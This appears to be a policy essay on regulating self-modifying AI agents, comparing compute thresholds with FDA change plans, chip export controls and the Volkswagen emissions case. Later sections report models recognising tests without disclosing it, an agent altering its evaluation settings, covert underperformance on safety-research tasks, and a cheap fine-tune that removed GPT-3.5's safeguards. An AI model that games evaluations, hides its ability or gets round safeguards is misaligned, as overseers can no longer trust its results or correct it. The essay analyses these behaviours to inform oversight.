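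A cheap change can have large effects while staying far below the line. Suppose a company trains the model on another 10 million tokens to stop it refusing dangerous requests. By the Commission's formula, this takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 operations,

which is one 500,000th of the amount that would make the company a provider. Ten million tokens is a generous allowance. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi at Princeton University got round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on just 10 examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

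A model's abilities can also improve a great deal with a small share of the computing originally used to train it. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into a reasoning model, R1. By the company's figures, this took about 147,000 hours of chip time, or about 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 39 to 80 per cent. V3's weights are public, so another company could have done the same work with far less than a third of V3's original computing.

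The fraction makes more sense as a way to decide who must do the paperwork. Thousands of companies adapt models for their own use, and few of them could write the documentation that the Act requires from a model's developer. The Commission wanted to spare them this work, and it presented the fraction as an indication rather than a definition. A company that removes a model's safeguards may also fall under other rules, depending on how it uses the result. But the fraction would miss nearly all self-modification if it were used as a trigger, because an agent that rewrites its notes, tools or permissions does no training and so has a share of zero.

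A rule based on a fraction would also have to specify whether successive changes are added together. If they were, an agent that retrained itself every day with 0.1 per cent of the original computing power would pass a one-third threshold after 334 days. If each day were counted separately, it would never pass the threshold.

### A change plan for an AI agent

Lawmakers could adapt the medical approach for AI agents instead. They would not need to choose among the meanings of self-modification, because the plan for each agent would list what may change. Take the agent that pays invoices of up to £500 from existing suppliers. Its developer might propose the following plan:

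| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Notes on how each supplier sets out its invoices | The agent makes the change itself, and the system logs it |
| A new tool for reading scanned invoices | The agent may build it, but can use it only after passing a test on 10,000 invoices it has not seen |
| New weights after retraining | The same test, a comparison with the original version, and release by a named person |
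| The £500 limit, the list of suppliers, the log or the test | New application |

The best feature of such a plan is that any significant change it omits needs permission. A statute that listed forbidden kinds of self-modification would miss any that its drafters had not thought of. Under a plan, an unforeseen change requires a new application, so the more likely mistake is requiring permission for a harmless change, which the regulator can correct by approving it.

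Plans also suit systems that change often. If the agent updates its tools 200 times a year, the regulator can review one procedure instead of 200 versions. A person does not have to approve every change, but the company remains responsible for all of them, including the ones the agent makes.

The FDA's scheme also deals with slow drift. Suppose the plan lets each new version of an agent score up to 2 percentage points below the last, because small differences may be chance. An agent that started out getting 90 per cent of invoices right could fall to 70 per cent after ten updates without breaking the rule. The FDA therefore recommends testing each version against the original as well as the previous one. If the same 2-point margin applied to both tests, the agent could never fall below 88 per cent.

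Section 515C applies a similar rule to competitors. Many devices reach the American market by showing that they are equivalent to one already on it. A manufacturer that uses this route must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not the version as later changed under a plan. A law on AI agents could fix the baseline in the same way, so that a system that had improved itself many times would not become the standard for the next approval.

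### Where the approach breaks down

A plan is useful to a manufacturer because it avoids repeated applications, but only where the law already requires approval, as it does for medical devices. The developer of an ordinary coding agent can change it at will today and would gain nothing from submitting a plan. Lawmakers would still need some other trigger to determine which agents need approval.

The medical scheme also depends on a fixed intended use. The FDA can ask whether the X-ray program still finds misplaced tubes because that is the program's only purpose. A planned update to a general-purpose agent may add abilities that nobody intended and that the plan's tests do not cover.

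In one example from the guidance, a manufacturer retrains software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable, and discovers that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation because it wants to advertise this ability and its plan had no method for testing predictions. An unadvertised ability in a hospital monitor will probably do little harm. But if a coding agent becomes much better at hacking while it learns to repair software, it is equally dangerous whether or not its developer mentions the new ability.

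The applicant must also be able to describe the changes beforehand. This is realistic for new X-ray machines but much less so for automated AI research, whose purpose is to find improvements that nobody has thought of. A developer could write "any change to the training method that raises accuracy", but the FDA would probably not accept anything so vague from a device manufacturer.

A regulator could respond by limiting the results of changes instead of the methods. The plan could allow any change, provided the new version scored below a set limit on tests of hacking and self-replication. That would be more practical, but it would make the plan another capability threshold, with the same disputes over tasks, tools and pass marks. The regulator would also have to trust that the tests covered every ability that mattered.

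Keeping the test data secret is harder when the system under test writes its own updates. A medical manufacturer can keep the test images from its engineers. An agent that could change evaluation settings, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, could in effect approve its own modifications. The test would have to run on computers the agent cannot reach, and someone other than the developer might have to own them.

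A change plan would mostly not cover research on successors, since it covers only changes to the approved product. A successor would need its own application when it reached the market. The law would have to require approval earlier to cover internal use before that point, just as California's AB 1 would require an earlier risk assessment.

The FDA is already finding it difficult to fit generative AI into its scheme. A manufacturer may build a device on another company's language model, which that company can update without asking the manufacturer. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, seeks advice on such devices but proposes no policy. According to Covington, it asks how manufacturers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to these updates. A manufacturer could insist on a frozen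 version of the model, but the developer may not want to maintain old versions for years.

The FDA's paper considers several ways to handle changes, from internal records to authorisation in advance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also suggests judging risk partly by what the software does, on a scale that rises from giving information to acting without supervision. This treats autonomy more as what the software is allowed to do than what it is able to do, and it works best when the manufacturer can say what the device is for.

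Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the performance of generative AI may drift even when nobody makes a distinct change, so a change plan would have nothing to apply to. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. The agency has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Nobody has yet tried a change plan on the kind of model that most AI agents use.

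These objections are much weaker for an agent with one job than for a general-purpose one. The invoice agent has a fixed purpose, its errors are easy to count, and its developer can foresee most useful changes. For a general-purpose agent, lawmakers could keep the part of the scheme that doesn't depend on predicting improvements. They could let the agent rewrite its notes and tools, but require new approval before anyone, including the agent, changes its spending limits, its logs or the list of actions that need permission.

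## Export controls and vehicle emissions: what happens around a numerical limit

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a few years old, but the United States has used numerical limits to control computer exports for decades. Companies have designed products around those limits, and officials have had to keep changing them. Emissions limits for cars have a similar history, including a case in which cars contained software to recognise the official test.

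### Limits on whole computers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell countries such as China, India and Russia any computer faster than a set limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained that MTOPS described a machine's raw speed but not how well it ran a particular program. Presidents repeatedly raised the limit as computers got faster.

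| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

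Some of these increases rested on weak evidence. The administration justified the January 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, and it named ten companies. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for a higher limit. GAO contacted the companies and found only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002.

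Congress had tried to prevent this with a 1997 law that required the president to justify each increase by assessing whether other countries sold similar computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the higher limits took effect. The European Commission, by contrast, has not yet changed its compute threshold.

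The limit also applied to one machine at a time. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid measure, partly because it did not account for clusters. However, officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that their capabilities were not comparable to those of a single powerful machine. A count of training compute has a similar gap because it does not measure how many copies of a model a company runs.

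The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into effect an international agreement on a new measure of computer performance. The formula multiplied a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if it had vector processors, which suit scientific work, and by 0.3 otherwise. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a computer without vector processors reached at a peak speed of 2.5 trillion. The new formula was easier to calculate, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no explanation for why officials preferred 0.75 to the other limits they considered. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now be exported to countries such as China without a licence.

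### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set a limit for chips used in AI. A chip needed a licence for China if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a speed, in trillions of operations per second, that came to at least 4,800 when multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handled.

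Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. A month later, the company announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It could still do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which put it over the processing limit (312 × 16 = 4,992). But Nvidia had cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, so the chip did not need a licence. The H800, a version of the faster H100, followed in 2023 with its connection speed cut from 900 to 400. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

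The bureau dropped the connection speed in October 2023. This was the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip is in the most restricted class if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's "performance density" is at least 5.92. The formulas are:

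total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bits

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-add step counts as two operations. The A800 does 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. The chip is over the limit on both tests.

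| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Over the 2022 limit? | Yes | No | No |
| Over the 2023 limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

The density test prevents buyers from getting round the limit by using more small chips. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it is in the restricted class. A designer could get below 5.92 by spreading the same circuits over a bigger chip, but that would cost more. The rule counts only the area made with modern manufacturing methods, so adding cheap silicon made with older methods would not help.

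Companies had complained that the 2022 rule allowed several ways to calculate a chip's speed. The 2023 rule requires them to use the highest theoretical rate the manufacturer claims, excluding the higher rates that chips can reach by skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises those higher rates in its data sheets, and using them would double the A800's figure.

The bureau also created a class for chips just below the main limit, which exporters could send to China only after notifying the government and waiting for its review. For data-centre chips, this class started at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell outside this class too.

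Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day. The government did not tell Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence until April 2025, when it sent the company a notice without first writing a new formula. The power to impose controls by notice makes it riskier to design a product just below a limit, but it also makes the limit less certain for everyone else.

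### The position in late 2026

Since January 2026, the government has considered licences for some restricted chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The rule names AMD's MI325X, which has a total processing performance of about 20,900 by AMD's published figures, so officials seem to have chosen the limit to fit an existing product. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an applicant must also show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips.

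House records show that the U.S. government approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped.

A limit on chips does not control who uses them. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the bureau announced that May that it would not enforce the requirement. The bureau had issued no replacement by June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

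In November 2026 the bureau added controls aimed at overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers, and that sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need licences because of the risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). Performance figures still determine which chips are covered, but the controls now depend much more on who the buyer is.

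### Ageing and designing to fit

Two different things went wrong with these limits, and they need different remedies.

A limit can become outdated even if nobody tries to avoid it. Nvidia's A100, its best data-centre chip in 2020, scores just above the limit of 4,800, whereas its B200, announced in 2024, scores about 36,000. The limit now covers chips much weaker than the best available. Officials can raise it, but they should first ask whether products near the old limit are still dangerous. Defense officials told GAO in 2006 that many exported computers soon became obsolete. GAO replied that a machine could be obsolete for the American government and still have military value to another country. Similarly, an AI model that can help make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

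A company can also design a product to fit just below the limit, as Goodhart's law would predict. Raising the limit does not prevent this, because the company can design to the new one. A better measure is one that a company can lower only by giving up the ability the law is meant to control. By that standard, the 2023 rule was a clear improvement. Nvidia got the H800 below the 2022 limit while keeping all of the H100's processing performance, but had to give up 85 per cent of that performance to get the H20 below the 2023 limit. The H20 still had the H100's full connection speed, and its memory was slightly faster than the H100's. The 2023 rule measured neither feature, though both are especially useful for running AI models after training.

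Regular updates therefore work well when a limit is ageing, but poorly when companies design products to fall just under it. A regulator can tell which problem it has by looking at where products fall. If they are spread evenly across the limit and drift upwards each year, the limit is ageing, whereas if they cluster just below it, companies are designing to fit.

### Volkswagen

Nvidia changed its chips openly, and anyone could check the specifications. Volkswagen, by contrast, put software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars produced far more nitrogen oxide pollution than in the test.

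Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed laboratory tests by California's air regulator. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could.

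The measurements did not show why the Volkswagens were so much dirtier. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators refused to certify its next models. The Environmental Protection Agency said emissions were up to 40 times the limit, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

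Regulators had reason to expect something like this. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled federal claims that their engines polluted more on the highway than in the official test. After that, regulators started testing trucks on the road, but they still approved cars based on laboratory results.

Much of the gap in Europe did not depend on Volkswagen's software. The same research group found in 2014 that recent diesel cars from several makers emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. The laboratory test was short, gentle and the same every time, so engineers could tune a car for it without software that recognised it. A regulator that looked only for deliberate cheating would have missed this.

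### On-road tests with a margin

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads. The car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of driving in town, on country roads and on the motorway. Traffic, weather and hills vary between tests, and the portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so the EU multiplies the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". For diesel cars, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

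| New types of car from | Factor | Limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

A car that emitted 150 milligrams per kilometre would have passed in 2018 and failed in 2020. The first factor, 2.1, was much larger than measurement error could explain, because it also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Critics saw it as a way of doubling the limit. The EU has reduced the margin in steps, but without a schedule it could easily have become permanent. Even a factor of 2.1 was far too small to hide a gap as large as the Jetta's.

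### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at its developer intending it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave.

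The figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 95 per cent of real tasks too, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use. If the rate were only 5 per cent, the model could nearly always tell the difference, and an evaluator would have much less reason to trust its good behaviour.

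A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. According to the AI news publication Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of testing weakened the evidence from its own test results.

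A more direct problem for capability thresholds is that a model may perform below its ability. OpenAI found this in GPT-6 Astra and reported it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when framed as capabilities research. It did not say that it was holding back. With a legal cut-off of 12 per cent, the framing would have determined whether the law covered the model.

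OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, rather than with recognizing that it was being tested, but did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so not every model has this problem. Still, the result shows that a score can depend on how a model views the task as well as on its ability.

These errors mostly make models look less capable than they are. A model that completes a difficult task without cheating has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked the ability, lacked the right tools or not used its full ability. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model has crossed a legal threshold than a low score is that it has not.

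### Which remedies carry over

Monitoring a model in use is the closest equivalent to an on-road emissions test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats pre-deployment audits, monitoring and investigations after incidents as the main parts of oversight. A regulator could compare audit results with monitoring data, as the West Virginia researchers compared laboratory and on-road emissions. Suppose a model's official time horizon is 6 hours, but logs show that it regularly completes customers' jobs that would take a skilled person 12 hours. A law with an 8-hour threshold could require a new test whenever the gap between the two figures exceeded a set size.

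This would work less well for abilities that people seldom use. A car produces exhaust whenever its engine runs, but a model's hacking ability may never show if nobody asks it to hack. Monitors can also miss poor effort, as OpenAI's mostly did with GPT-6 Astra. For a model that a developer uses only internally, the regulator would need access to the developer's logs.

Surprise tests would do more to prevent cheating by developers than by models. Since 2020, EU countries have had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before. An AI regulator could buy ordinary access to a released model and test it unannounced, which would show whether the company had submitted a special version for approval. But the model may still detect from the tasks that it is being tested, even when its developer does not know. Using tasks from real work, with the customer's permission,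 should make this less likely.

The safety margin for an AI threshold should run in the opposite direction from the one for car emissions. The EU lets a car emit slightly more on the road than in the laboratory, in case the equipment reads too high. Tests of AI models are more likely to underestimate ability, so the legal cut-off should be below the level that worries lawmakers. If they were worried about a horizon of 8 hours and thought tests might miss half of a model's ability, they would set the cut-off at 4 hours. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work this way. However, a margin can only cover errors of a roughly known size, and nobody knows how much ability a model might hide by deliberately underperforming.

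Penalties work if there is someone to deter. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and two of its employees went to prison. The EU can now fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Similar penalties could deter a company from training a model to do badly on a test or hiding a better result. They would not deter the model, and it would be unfair to punish a company for underperformance it had neither caused nor noticed.

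A duty to disclose would cover more cases. American law already requires carmakers to describe any software that reduces emissions controls in particular conditions, so regulators did not have to prove that Volkswagen's whole management knew about the deception. A similar rule could require AI developers to report any training or instruction that lowers a model's scores, and any sign that the model can do better than its official results.

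Some of those reductions would be legitimate, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but companies could stretch an exception that allowed them. European law lets carmakers reduce emissions controls to protect the engine, and some used this to justify software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that justification in 2022, because much of Europe is colder than 15 degrees for most of the year. A regulator measuring an AI model's hacking ability should test a version without the refusals, since someone may later find a way round them.

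A count of training operations avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, because it does not depend on how the model behaves. Developers can still miscount, and the threshold can still become outdated. A law could use both compute and test results but weight them differently. A high score could bring a model into the law's scope even if training it took little computing power, but a low score alone could not exempt a model above the compute threshold. When a developer uses benchmark results to rebut the EU's presumption, the Commission has good reason to ask for records of the model's real use as well.
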